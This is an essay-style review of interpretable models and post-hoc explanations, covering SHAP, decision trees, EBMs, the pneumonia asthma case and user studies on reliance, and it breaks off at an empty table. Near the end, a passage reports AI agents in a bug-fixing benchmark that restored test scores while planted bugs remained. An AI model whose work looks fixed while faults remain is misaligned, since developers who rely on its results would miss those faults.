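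Now the change of address gets about 94 percent of the credit. Both calculations are exact, and they use the same applicant, model and decision. The results differ because the zero baseline compares her with somebody who had done neither thing, while the population baseline compares her with the average applicant. The model is fully readable, so the ambiguity does not come from opacity.

People often defend SHAP by citing a theorem that only Shapley values divide a total in a way that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the theorem applies only once the value function v is defined, and that researchers have defined it in several ways that give very different results. A zero baseline is especially awkward for inputs where zero has no natural meaning, such as height and weight in an example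 from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, also found that for a single simple model, the most important input and even the sign of a contribution could change depending on whether they explained the probability, its log-odds or the final yes or no.

### Inputs that move together

Averaging over other applicants gets harder when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model uses only income, but the data also include tax paid, which follows income exactly. If the software fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, tax gets no credit, as expected. If it averages only over people who match the applicant on the known inputs, learning her tax reveals her income, so tax gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

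Sundararajan and Najmi show this on real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten inputs, and the finished model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The matching method still gave credit to the other seven. It was also very sensitive to noise. When they added a tiny amount to the data, so that no two patients had exactly the same value for any input, every input received the same credit. Any single value was then enough to identify the patient, so whichever input came first in an order received all the credit.

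Filling in inputs independently avoids these results, but the software then has to run the model on people who cannot exist, such as someone with a high income who pays no tax. The model's output for such people may be arbitrary because its training data included none.

Correlation also causes trouble for readers of an interpretable model. If x₂ always equals x₁, then the scores 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are identical for every real applicant. A scorecard based on the first would attribute a refusal to income, the second to tax, and the third to both equally. Each scorecard gives an exact trace of its own computation, but a detail of the training algorithm may determine which one the bank gets. A reader cannot learn from the scorecard whether income or tax matters in the world.

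### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin's main argument against post-hoc explanation is that it cannot be completely faithful to the model. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model on 90 percent of cases, it is wrong on the other 10 percent, and she says users then cannot trust the explanations or the model behind them.

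The 10 percent figure is a manageable problem, because the bank can run both models on the applicant in question. If their outputs differ, the explanation is wrong for that applicant. Rudin raises a harder problem, which is that two models can produce the same output for different reasons. Most models that predict arrests use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so a second model could predict the same arrests with the rule "this person is black". It would match the first model's outputs but misdescribe how the first model computed them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

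An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin gives the example of heat maps that show which parts of an image a neural network responds to. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

Her argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to simplified copies of a model, such as the ones LIME produces around each case. It does not apply to exactly computed Shapley values. Those in the fraud example all describe the model correctly, and they differ because they answer different questions. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. If a bank's model refuses everyone who went bankrupt in the past year, then "you went bankrupt in March, and nothing else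 on your form could have changed the result" is completely true and far shorter than the model. Such statements are hard to find and prove for a neural network.

### Different methods, different reasons

People who use tools to explain black-box models often find that the tools disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, for example about which inputs mattered most or whether an input counted for or against the prediction.

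Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10 percent of the top words in the same positions. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings from two methods that worked on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

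The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, a linear model that anyone can read. Two methods can disagree and both be right if they measure different things. Suppose the risk score is 3 × missed payments + 1 × open loans, and an applicant has no missed payments and two open loans. A method that measures how fast the score would change with each input ranks missed payments first, because 3 is more than 1. A method that measures how much each input added to the score ranks open loans first, because they added 2 and missed payments added 0.

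This probably causes much of the measured disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found that the methods based on gradients (rates of change) fell into two groups on the COMPAS data. Methods agreed strongly within each group and disagreed strongly across groups, as one would expect if the groups were measuring different things. Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network compared with logistic regression, so a simpler form helps somewhat. The larger advantage of a readable model is that an analyst who gets two answers can see from the formula what each one means.

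When explanations of a neural network's decision conflict, analysts seem to have no agreed way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose. In 86 percent of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would make the analysts' choice easier, but agreement does not prove that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods could share the same mistake.

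### When a tree gives too many reasons

Decision trees look much safer, because the path from the first question to the end point seems to be the explanation. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who have a short credit history and no guarantor, or who have recently gone bankrupt, which in symbols is (x₁ and x₂) or x₃. The tree checks credit history first. An applicant with a short history, a guarantor and a recent bankruptcy (1, 0, 1) follows the path from short history to guarantor to recent bankruptcy to refusal.

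Only the bankruptcy affects the decision. She would be refused even with a long credit history, but if the bank sends her the path as its reasons, she may spend years building one. The path also lists having a guarantor as one of the conditions for refusing her.

Asking about bankruptcy first corrects her explanation but adds an irrelevant condition to someone else's. An applicant refused for having a short history and no guarantor now gets a path of three conditions, including the absence of a bankruptcy, which played no part in his refusal. For this rule, some path contains an unnecessary condition whichever question comes first.

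Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, showed that a path through a decision tree can include conditions that aren't needed to explain the decision. In one example, standard software learned a tree for the rule (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄). Removing any question from the tree would have made it less accurate, yet one path had four conditions where two were enough. They also proved that the gap between the number of conditions on a path and the number needed can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases.

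In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), Izza and colleagues used two programs to train trees on dozens of public datasets. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths from one program and 46.9 percent from the other contained at least one unnecessary condition. These paths covered 20.1 and 37.7 percent of all possible combinations of inputs, respectively, but the share of real people affected could be higher or lower because some combinations are much more common than others. In published trees from algorithms designed to find the best small tree, between 55 and 75 percent of the paths had at least one unnecessary condition. The longest explanations came from deep trees. One path through a tree for thyroid disease had 40 conditions, although five or six inputs were enough to determine the answer.

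Even when a decision tree's path includes unnecessary conditions, it is a faithful record of what the computer did and always contains a sufficient reason for the decision. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations, but that seems too strong for tracing a decision. The unnecessary conditions are also easy to remove. The software tries dropping each condition in turn and leaves it out if no end point with a different answer becomes reachable. Doing this for a whole tree took a fraction of a second on average.

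The trimmed reason may not be the only one. If the applicant had also lacked a guarantor, her bankruptcy alone would have been enough to refuse her, and so would her short history together with the missing guarantor. In one of the trees that Izza and colleagues examined, a single path of ten questions had 39 different explanations, each with no unnecessary conditions. A bank that reports one such explanation is telling the truth, but an applicant who fixes only that problem could be refused again for another.

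### Which questions have quick answers?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, by how much computing it takes to answer questions about one decision. In the table, "easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known method stays within such a limit in the worst case.

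| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Are these inputs enough to fix the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that is enough? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

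For a linear model, a computer can find the fewest input changes that would flip a decision. It ranks the inputs by how far changing each would move the score towards the other answer, then changes them in that order until the decision flips. The same procedure works on the loan scorecard, where changing the duration alone is enough, because it can add up to 28 points and the applicant needs only ten. For a tree, the computer works backwards from the end points and counts the fewest changes needed to reach each one. Neither method works for neural networks, because a network can represent any logical formula, and a quick method for networks would also solve problems that computer scientists believe have no quick solution.

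The result for trees is consistent with the fast trimming method above. Trimming finds a set of conditions from which none can be removed, but another set on the same tree might be shorter, and finding the shortest is the hard problem. Barceló and colleagues show that the counting problem in the last row becomes manageable for linear models when the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in most scorecards, but remains hard for neural networks even then.

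*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to statements such as "even if you had asked for half the money, the bank would have refused". These are again easy to compute for trees and linear models and hard to compute for neural networks.

These results support the usual ranking of models, with two reservations. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, which also depends on people. The results also concern the worst case as models grow. For example, the loan scorecard divides its six inputs into bands, which gives 6 × 7 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 6,720 possible applications. A laptop could run all of them through a neural network that used the same bands in moments and answer each question in the table exactly, although nobody could read the network. With 130 yes-or-no inputs, there would be more than 10³⁹ combinations, too many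 to check.

### Mistakes on the form

The number of inputs also decides how often a form contains a mistake, and Rudin notes that typing errors on COMPAS forms have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail. The share of faulty forms given earlier, for 130 entries and a 1 percent error rate, comes from the formula

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

The same formula gives about 6 percent for a form with six entries, like the loan card's, however hard the model is to understand. Designers of interpretable models tend to use fewer inputs, which helps in practice, but the designer of a black box could also shorten the form.

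Not every typing error changes a decision. If a clerk entered the applicant's 26 months as 62, she would lose nine points and the bank would still refuse her. If he entered 2 months, she would score 229 and get the loan. With either kind of model, she could spot the mistake if the bank showed her the data it had used. With the scorecard, she could then work out for herself whether the mistake had changed the decision, but with a black box she would have to ask the bank to run the model again.

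## Are errors easier to find and fix in an interpretable model?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also trained a less accurate rule-based system, and one of its rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But pneumonia is more dangerous for asthmatics, and a hospital that relied on the rule would have sent them home without that treatment.

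*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project team then rejected the neural networks. If the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks certainly had too. The team could fix that in several ways, such as dropping the asthma input, but had no good way to find out what else the networks had got wrong. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

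Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model of the kind now called an EBM on 14,199 of these patients. It had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The plot for asthma showed the old error again, with lower predicted risk for patients who had asthma. The plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed similar drops, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain error as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rule about chest pain. People who inspect only one model can therefore miss errors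 that another model has learned from the same data.

An accuracy test could not have caught the asthma error. The asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care, so a model that predicted low risk for them scored well. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a later talk that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under normal care. It is wrong only for deciding who gets that care. The plot showed the pattern, but someone still needed medical knowledge to recognize it as a problem.

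### Editing a curve

An EBM divides the range of each input into small intervals and stores a score for each one. A developer can edit a curve by overwriting some of those scores, without retraining the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors do this with a mouse. They can flatten part of a curve, draw a straight line across a bump, force a section to rise steadily, or delete an input's effect altogether.

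Wang and colleagues used the tool on the pneumonia model with a doctor. They deleted the effect of asthma. The curve for age dropped sharply after 100, probably because the data included so few people that old, so they gave these patients the same score as slightly younger ones. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, and of the 28 patients affected in the sample, the edited model wrongly flagged two more who had survived. The doctors still considered the edited model safer.

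These made-up numbers show how an edit works and how it can fail. A patient with asthma has a baseline score of −2.2. Her other inputs add 0.5, and asthma subtracts 0.5. The hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 15 percent. In the last three rows, the data also record inhaler use, and nearly all patients with asthma use an inhaler.

| Version of the model | Asthma | Inhaler | Total score | Predicted risk |
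|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.50 | not in data | −2.20 | 10.0% |
| Asthma set to zero | 0 | not in data | −1.70 | 15.4% |
| Original, with inhaler | −0.25 | −0.25 | −2.20 | 10.0% |
| With inhaler, asthma set to zero | 0 | −0.25 | −1.95 | 12.5% |
| With inhaler, asthma column deleted, model retrained | none | −0.50 | −2.20 | 10.0% |

If the data have no inhaler column, deleting the asthma effect corrects the error and the hospital admits the patient. If the column is present, training splits the false benefit between the two inputs, so the deletion removes only half of it and the hospital still sends her home. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is worse, because the model then assigns the whole false benefit to the inhaler. The real pneumonia data contain inputs that could cause the same problem, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease.

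The false benefit of asthma can also appear in a term for a pair of inputs, such as asthma and age. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that the same function can often be split into single-input curves and interaction terms in many ways, so someone editing the model has to check every term that involves asthma.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another possible repair, adding an input highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. The new model would probably show asthma raising the risk, as doctors expect. But the false benefit may have shifted to the new input. A patient with both traits could then get about the same total risk as before, even though the asthma plot now looks right. The safest check after any edit is to run the model on real asthmatic patients and look at their total risk.

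Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to use GAM Changer to edit a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt looked less likely to repay than those with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, since people with no debt may have no experience with loans. Two of the five changed it anyway, one because he did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant worried that anyone could use the tool to add whatever relationship they wanted. GAM Changer therefore keeps a log of every edit and lets users undo it. Nobody has yet shown that patients do better under edited medical models, and past records cannot settle the question because they reflect the care that patients received.

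### Which faults does a plot show?

The asthma fault was especially easy to find by reading the model, because it involved one named input and doctors already knew the right answer. Other faults are harder to see, and some are outside the model.

| Fault | Does reading the model reveal it? | What else can find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Rarely | Checking individual training records |
| Information from the future | Often, if the input has a clear name | A test using only data available at decision time |
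| Spurious input | Yes for a named column, no for a detail in an image | Adding or removing the input and rerunning |
| Missing-value code | Often, as a spike or dip | Counting how often each value occurs |
| Drift | No | Monitoring errors on new cases |
| Bad threshold | No | Counting both kinds of error at that threshold |
| Pipeline fault | Rarely | Running known cases through the whole system |

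The best-documented errors found with interpretable models involve missing-value codes. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea, a kidney test, meant that nobody had measured it. The model's curve showed low risk at zero, presumably because doctors do not order the test for patients who look healthy. The heart rate plot looked even odder, and when Caruana and colleagues investigated, they found that 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered a zero.

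Suppose a loan model uses the number of reminder letters a borrower has received. The bank sends those letters only after a missed payment, so the input includes information the bank wouldn't have when deciding whether to lend. This raises the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, because the test records include the letters too. A loan officer who sees an interpretable model's steep curve for "reminder letters" would probably notice the problem at once. She might also notice it in a SHAP chart of a black-box model, since the input would be near the top.

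Wrong labels are much harder to see in a plot. If clerks enter 5 percent of outcomes wrongly at random, every curve becomes a little flatter but keeps its general shape. If one branch records its defaults as repaid loans, it will look unusually safe, and a reader cannot distinguish it from a branch that really is safe.

Reading the model cannot reveal drift, because the curves describe its training data. It also cannot reveal a bad threshold, because someone chooses the threshold after training.

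### Equally accurate models with different curves

An additive model's plots may not show a fault that should be visible in them. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained additive models on ten datasets with nine algorithms. Four of the algorithms were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another, but they often produced very different curves. In one model of the COMPAS data, the length of a defendant's stay in jail had no effect on risk, while in another, risk rose strongly with it.

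One of the datasets covers patients in intensive care and includes a measure of how well their lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip this test for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at exactly 332, which a careful reader would find suspicious. A model made of smooth curves could not fit such a narrow dip, so it spread the effect over a range from about 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk for patients whose actual measurements fell in that range. The two models' AUCs were 83.4 and 82.8 percent, so a hospital choosing between them by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer the one that showed the fault.

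EBM curves can also contain jumps that are not real. The EBM curve for blood pressure in the same data dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those round numbers. But when they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that followed a smooth curve, the tree-based models, including the EBM, still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. An analyst who sees a jump should therefore check the records, and might train a second kind of additive model to see whether the jump is still there.

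### Do people notice the faults?

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists find faults that the plots make visible. They planted several common problems in census data on income. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so that predicted income spiked at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored a model, six using an EBM with its plots and five using a boosted-tree model with SHAP. The researchers asked about each problem area and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

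Only four of the eleven participants questioned the spike at 38. Three noticed that two columns held the same information about education, three noticed badly chosen categories for working hours, and one noticed that three job categories were really the same. In total, they made 11 of a possible 44 detections. They did better on two questions that needed little reading of plots. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

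They were still confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One EBM user saw the spike, did not know why it was there, and concluded that it made sense because the explanation showed it clearly.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those given EBM plots answered factual questions about them more accurately and with less mental effort than those given SHAP plots. The researchers showed some participants charts with swapped labels, which made the least important inputs appear to be the most important. This lowered participants' confidence in the model, more among EBM users than among SHAP users. Even so, few people in any group expressed suspicion, and about two-thirds of all participants rated the model ready for use.

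This study had no group without plots, so it could not show whether the plots helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues included such a group in a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They gave 119 practitioners a similar dataset with two planted faults and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The control group had a boosted-tree model and a notebook for writing their own analysis.

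| What participants had | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 59% | 20 minutes |
| EBM plots | 44% | 4 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 5 minutes |
| Interactive dashboard for an EBM | 41% | 3 minutes |
| Interactive dashboard for a boosted-tree model | 42% | 5 minutes |

People with ready-made plots did worse, probably because they stopped at the first plausible answer. The control group wrote more code and read more documentation. Results were almost the same for the EBM and SHAP, so the form of the model seems to have mattered less than how carefully people worked.

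The experiment may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers wrote some of the wrong answers to match what a quick look at the charts would suggest. This made those answers more tempting to people who had the charts. The questions also measured understanding rather than the ability to fix errors. Still, the result counts against the view that people will notice a model's faults simply because they can read it. In the pneumonia case, medical experts and the model's developers examined the terms together and had a strong reason to look for danger, whereas a data scientist with five minutes and no knowledge of the field may find very little.

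### Explanations and hidden signals

Image models are almost impossible to read directly, so developers depend on post-hoc explanations. Rudin argues that this makes debugging harder because developers then have to troubleshoot two models, the black box and its explanation.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested post hoc explanations on neural networks with known faults. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the hand x-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, and the network learned to use the tag instead of the bones. They planted similar signals in knee x-rays and photographs of dogs, using stripes and a blurred background as well as the tag.

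The researchers tried heat maps, concept tests and training-example rankings. Concept tests measure how strongly an idea that the user names, such as "stripes", influences a prediction, and training-example rankings list the training images that most affected it. When the researchers knew about the tag and supplied images that contained it, the heat maps highlighted it. But the heat maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it, which would lead a developer to look for a fault that did not exist. The heat maps and the concept tests both performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

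In another experiment, 200 people rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. Among people who had not been warned about hidden signals, it was 3 with each kind of explanation, so they were more cautious but did not reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only the group given concept tests rejected it, with a median of 2. Explanations seem more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for noticing one in the first place.

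*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and reported more hopeful results, which suggest that some explanations may contain enough information to reveal an unknown signal, but not that people would notice it. Neither study included an interpretable model, so neither can show that one would have done better. Concept bottleneck models offer a partial alternative for images. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), users marked spurious concepts for removal, though the user study had only six sessions with students.

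### Finding faults without reading the model

Developers have good ways to debug a black box without explaining it. The simplest is a behavioural test, in which they change an input and run the model again. Adebayo and colleagues used one to confirm that their faulty networks were faulty. They took untagged images that the network had placed in other age groups, added the tag, and measured the share that it now placed in the pre-puberty group. They called a network faulty if this share was above 85 percent, and sound if it was below 10 percent for every signal they had planted.

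The same test would have found the asthma error in the 1990s. The team could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record, checked whether the neural network's estimate fell, and done the same for all 46 inputs. But a neural network can combine inputs in any way, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, so a developer can test only some combinations. The additive model has only 56 terms, and a doctor who has looked at all 56 plots has seen every effect in the model. This advantage does come from the model's form, but it shrinks as the number of terms grows. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and they examined its predictions for three patients rather than the whole model.

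Subgroup searches look for groups of cases in which a model makes unusually many errors. A plotted curve cannot reveal these groups because it shows what the model adds for each input, not how often the answer is wrong. For example, Chang and colleagues used census data on income to compare a regular EBM with a version that relied on fewer inputs. The second version's error, measured by how much probability it gave to the wrong answer, was 5 percent higher overall but 19 percent higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people. The plots did not show this gap, which the researchers found by calculating the error for each group.

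Software can search for such groups automatically. *HiBug2* (2025) does this for image models, and all four practitioners who tried it preferred it to an earlier version. The trial was small and included no comparison with other debugging methods, so it is weak evidence of how many faults people would find with HiBug2.

Tracing a prediction to its training examples can help developers find wrong labels. If a model gives a strange answer, a developer can rank the training examples by their influence on it and check the top few by hand. A mislabelled loan may be obvious in its own file but impossible to pick out in a curve based on thousands of loans. However, the developer has to choose a relevant prediction to trace. In the x-ray experiment, the method pointed to tagged training images only when the researchers traced the prediction for an image that had the tag.

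Many faults occur before the data reach the model or after it has produced an answer. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, note that explanation methods concentrate on the model's output and neglect the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality checks. Newer debugging tools examine more than the output. *DeepFix* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks both the dataset and the model's errors. It can, for instance, link a high error rate to a shortage of examples of one class, then rank the likely causes and suggest repairs. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) tested a diagnostic tool with 21 developers. Each chose repairs for four real faults, two with the tool's diagnosis and two with only the logs and outputs. All the faults were in transformers,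 the type of neural network behind language models, so the study does not compare them with interpretable models.

The largest change since the older studies is that AI agents now do much of the repair work. *BuggyMLE* (2026) planted one, five or ten bugs in machine-learning pipelines and asked agents to fix them. The best agents located nearly all the bugs and fixed most of those they tried to change. But on the tasks with ten bugs, the test score sometimes recovered while some bugs remained, so a developer who stopped once the score looked normal would have missed them. This happened most often with Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the strongest models.

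Every model in the study was worse at fixing silent bugs, which affect the final predictions but not the validation score that developers watch. For example, a program might convert temperatures to Celsius in the training and validation data but leave them in Fahrenheit for new patients. An interpretable model would not reveal this bug either, because its curves would come from the correctly converted data and look sensible. A developer could find the bug by running a patient record with a known temperature through the whole system and checking the value that reaches the model.

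## Do people rely on interpretable models more wisely?

Most people who use a predictive model, such as loan officers and nurses, never debug it. They see one prediction at a time and decide whether to act on it. Rudin and colleagues expect them to do better with an interpretable model, because they can combine it with what they know about the case. Experiments have given mixed results, partly because researchers have measured three different things and often called all of them trust.

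Researchers measure stated trust with questionnaires and reliance by what people do, such as how often they follow a model's advice. Appropriate reliance also depends on whether the advice was right, so there are four possible outcomes: people can follow or reject correct advice, and follow or reject incorrect advice.

| | User follows the model | User overrules the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Correct decision | Mistake (under-reliance) |
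| Model is wrong | Mistake (over-reliance) | Correct decision |

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and is right on 80 of 100 cases. A nurse follows it on 70 of those 80 and overrules it on 10 of the other 20, so she makes 80 correct decisions. A new display then raises her trust. She follows the model on 76 of the 80 cases where it is right, but overrules it on only 4 of the 20 where it is wrong. She now follows it 92 times instead of 80 and still makes 80 correct decisions. Her decisions improve only if the display helps her distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If she followed it on 76 of the 80 and overruled it on 12 of the 20, she would make 88 correct decisions.

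When the answer is a number, people can follow a model partway. Researchers then measure the distance between a person's final estimate and the model's prediction, or they calculate the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone values an apartment at $800,000, sees a model's prediction of $1.2 million and changes their estimate to $1.1 million, the weight of advice is 300,000 / 400,000, or 0.75. Someone who estimated $1.1 million from the start and kept that estimate ends up equally close to the model's prediction, but their weight of advice is zero.

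### Apartment prices with and without the formula

The best-known experiments on this question come from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and registered their hypotheses before each of four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, but some people had a model that used only two of them, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had a model that used all eight. Within each group, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Both models explained about 82 percent of the variation in prices, and their rounded predictions were the same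 for nearly every apartment in the experiments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call the version without coefficients a black box, but it was a short linear formula that the researchers had hidden. The comparison is unusually clean because the model's form stayed the same and only what people could see of it changed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practiced on ten apartments, where they were shown the real prices, and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers expected.

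On the ten ordinary apartments, the model's average error was smaller than that of the people it was helping, so they would have gained by following it more closely. But people who could see the two-input formula stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people with the hidden eight-input one. The study was large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so any real effect was probably smaller than that. People with the visible formula did report more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

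The last two apartments had odd layouts. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom and ignores the number of bedrooms. One apartment was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one-bedroom with three, which the two-input formula prices $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. On the invented apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. On the real one, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction, but those who saw the coefficients estimated the sale price less accurately, and people with no model were more accurate than both groups.

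A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere, and the main results were the same. In both experiments, when judging ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's output, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had planned, but it happened twice. An EBM usually has far more than eight terms.

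### Why did the formula make mistakes harder to catch?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people with a table of coefficients to look at were overloaded with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment and missed its odd layout. A second possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's output still on the screen. People with the formula had guessed the output well, so the number they saw was too high for the apartment. People without it had apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed below its actual output, which pulled their final estimates in the right direction.

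The third experiment asked 1,000 people to price all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then revise their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, visible coefficients did not make the mistakes harder to correct. Pricing each apartment themselves first may have made people look at it properly. The evidence that guessing first helps is only suggestive, though, because it comes from comparing separate experiments, and the third also had a shorter practice round and no longer asked people to guess the model's output. The weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one, and it did not change when the researchers described the predictions as coming from a human expert.

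In a pilot for this experiment, people gave a first guess just before seeing each prediction. Those with the two-input formula started closer to the model's answer than the others did. They had apparently learned the formula's prices for a bathroom and a square foot, and had begun to value apartments accordingly. This is useful for ordinary apartments, but anyone who has learned the formula this way will also tend to overprice a third bathroom.

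The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation directly. The researchers used only the two-input model and stopped asking participants to guess its output, so that the guess could not act as an anchor. Half of the 800 participants saw a message in red whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who didn't see them. The message led people to correct the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

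That fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, because the message also asked people to take the layout into account, which could have overcome almost any cause of the problem. The formula may instead have made the high price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each seem to explain the total. The remedy is available for either kind of model, because software can flag an unusual case even if nobody can read the model that prices it.

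Reading the formula did help the researchers themselves. They designed the odd apartments by seeing from the coefficients how much an extra bathroom raised the model's predicted price. Like the doctors who examined the pneumonia model, they were looking for faults, while the participants were pricing twelve apartments for a flat fee of $2.50. The experiments also covered only one model with one kind of mistake, and the participants were members of the public, so trained appraisers might have behaved differently.

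### Concepts that users can check

A concept bottleneck model gives its user a list of concepts to check and correct in each case, which is more specific than a formula. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps, with 705 participants across two studies. Only two earlier studies had measured how well people decide with concept explanations, and they had 15 and 13 lay participants per group.

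In one study, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent with the help of a model that looked for six concepts, such as time pressure or a request for a reply. In the other, they sorted photographs of birds into two species of sparrow, using concepts such as a white throat or a striped chest. Each participant judged ten items and received no feedback. The model got eight of the ten right, so it would have scored 80 percent alone. The table shows how many items participants got right with each kind of support.

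| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
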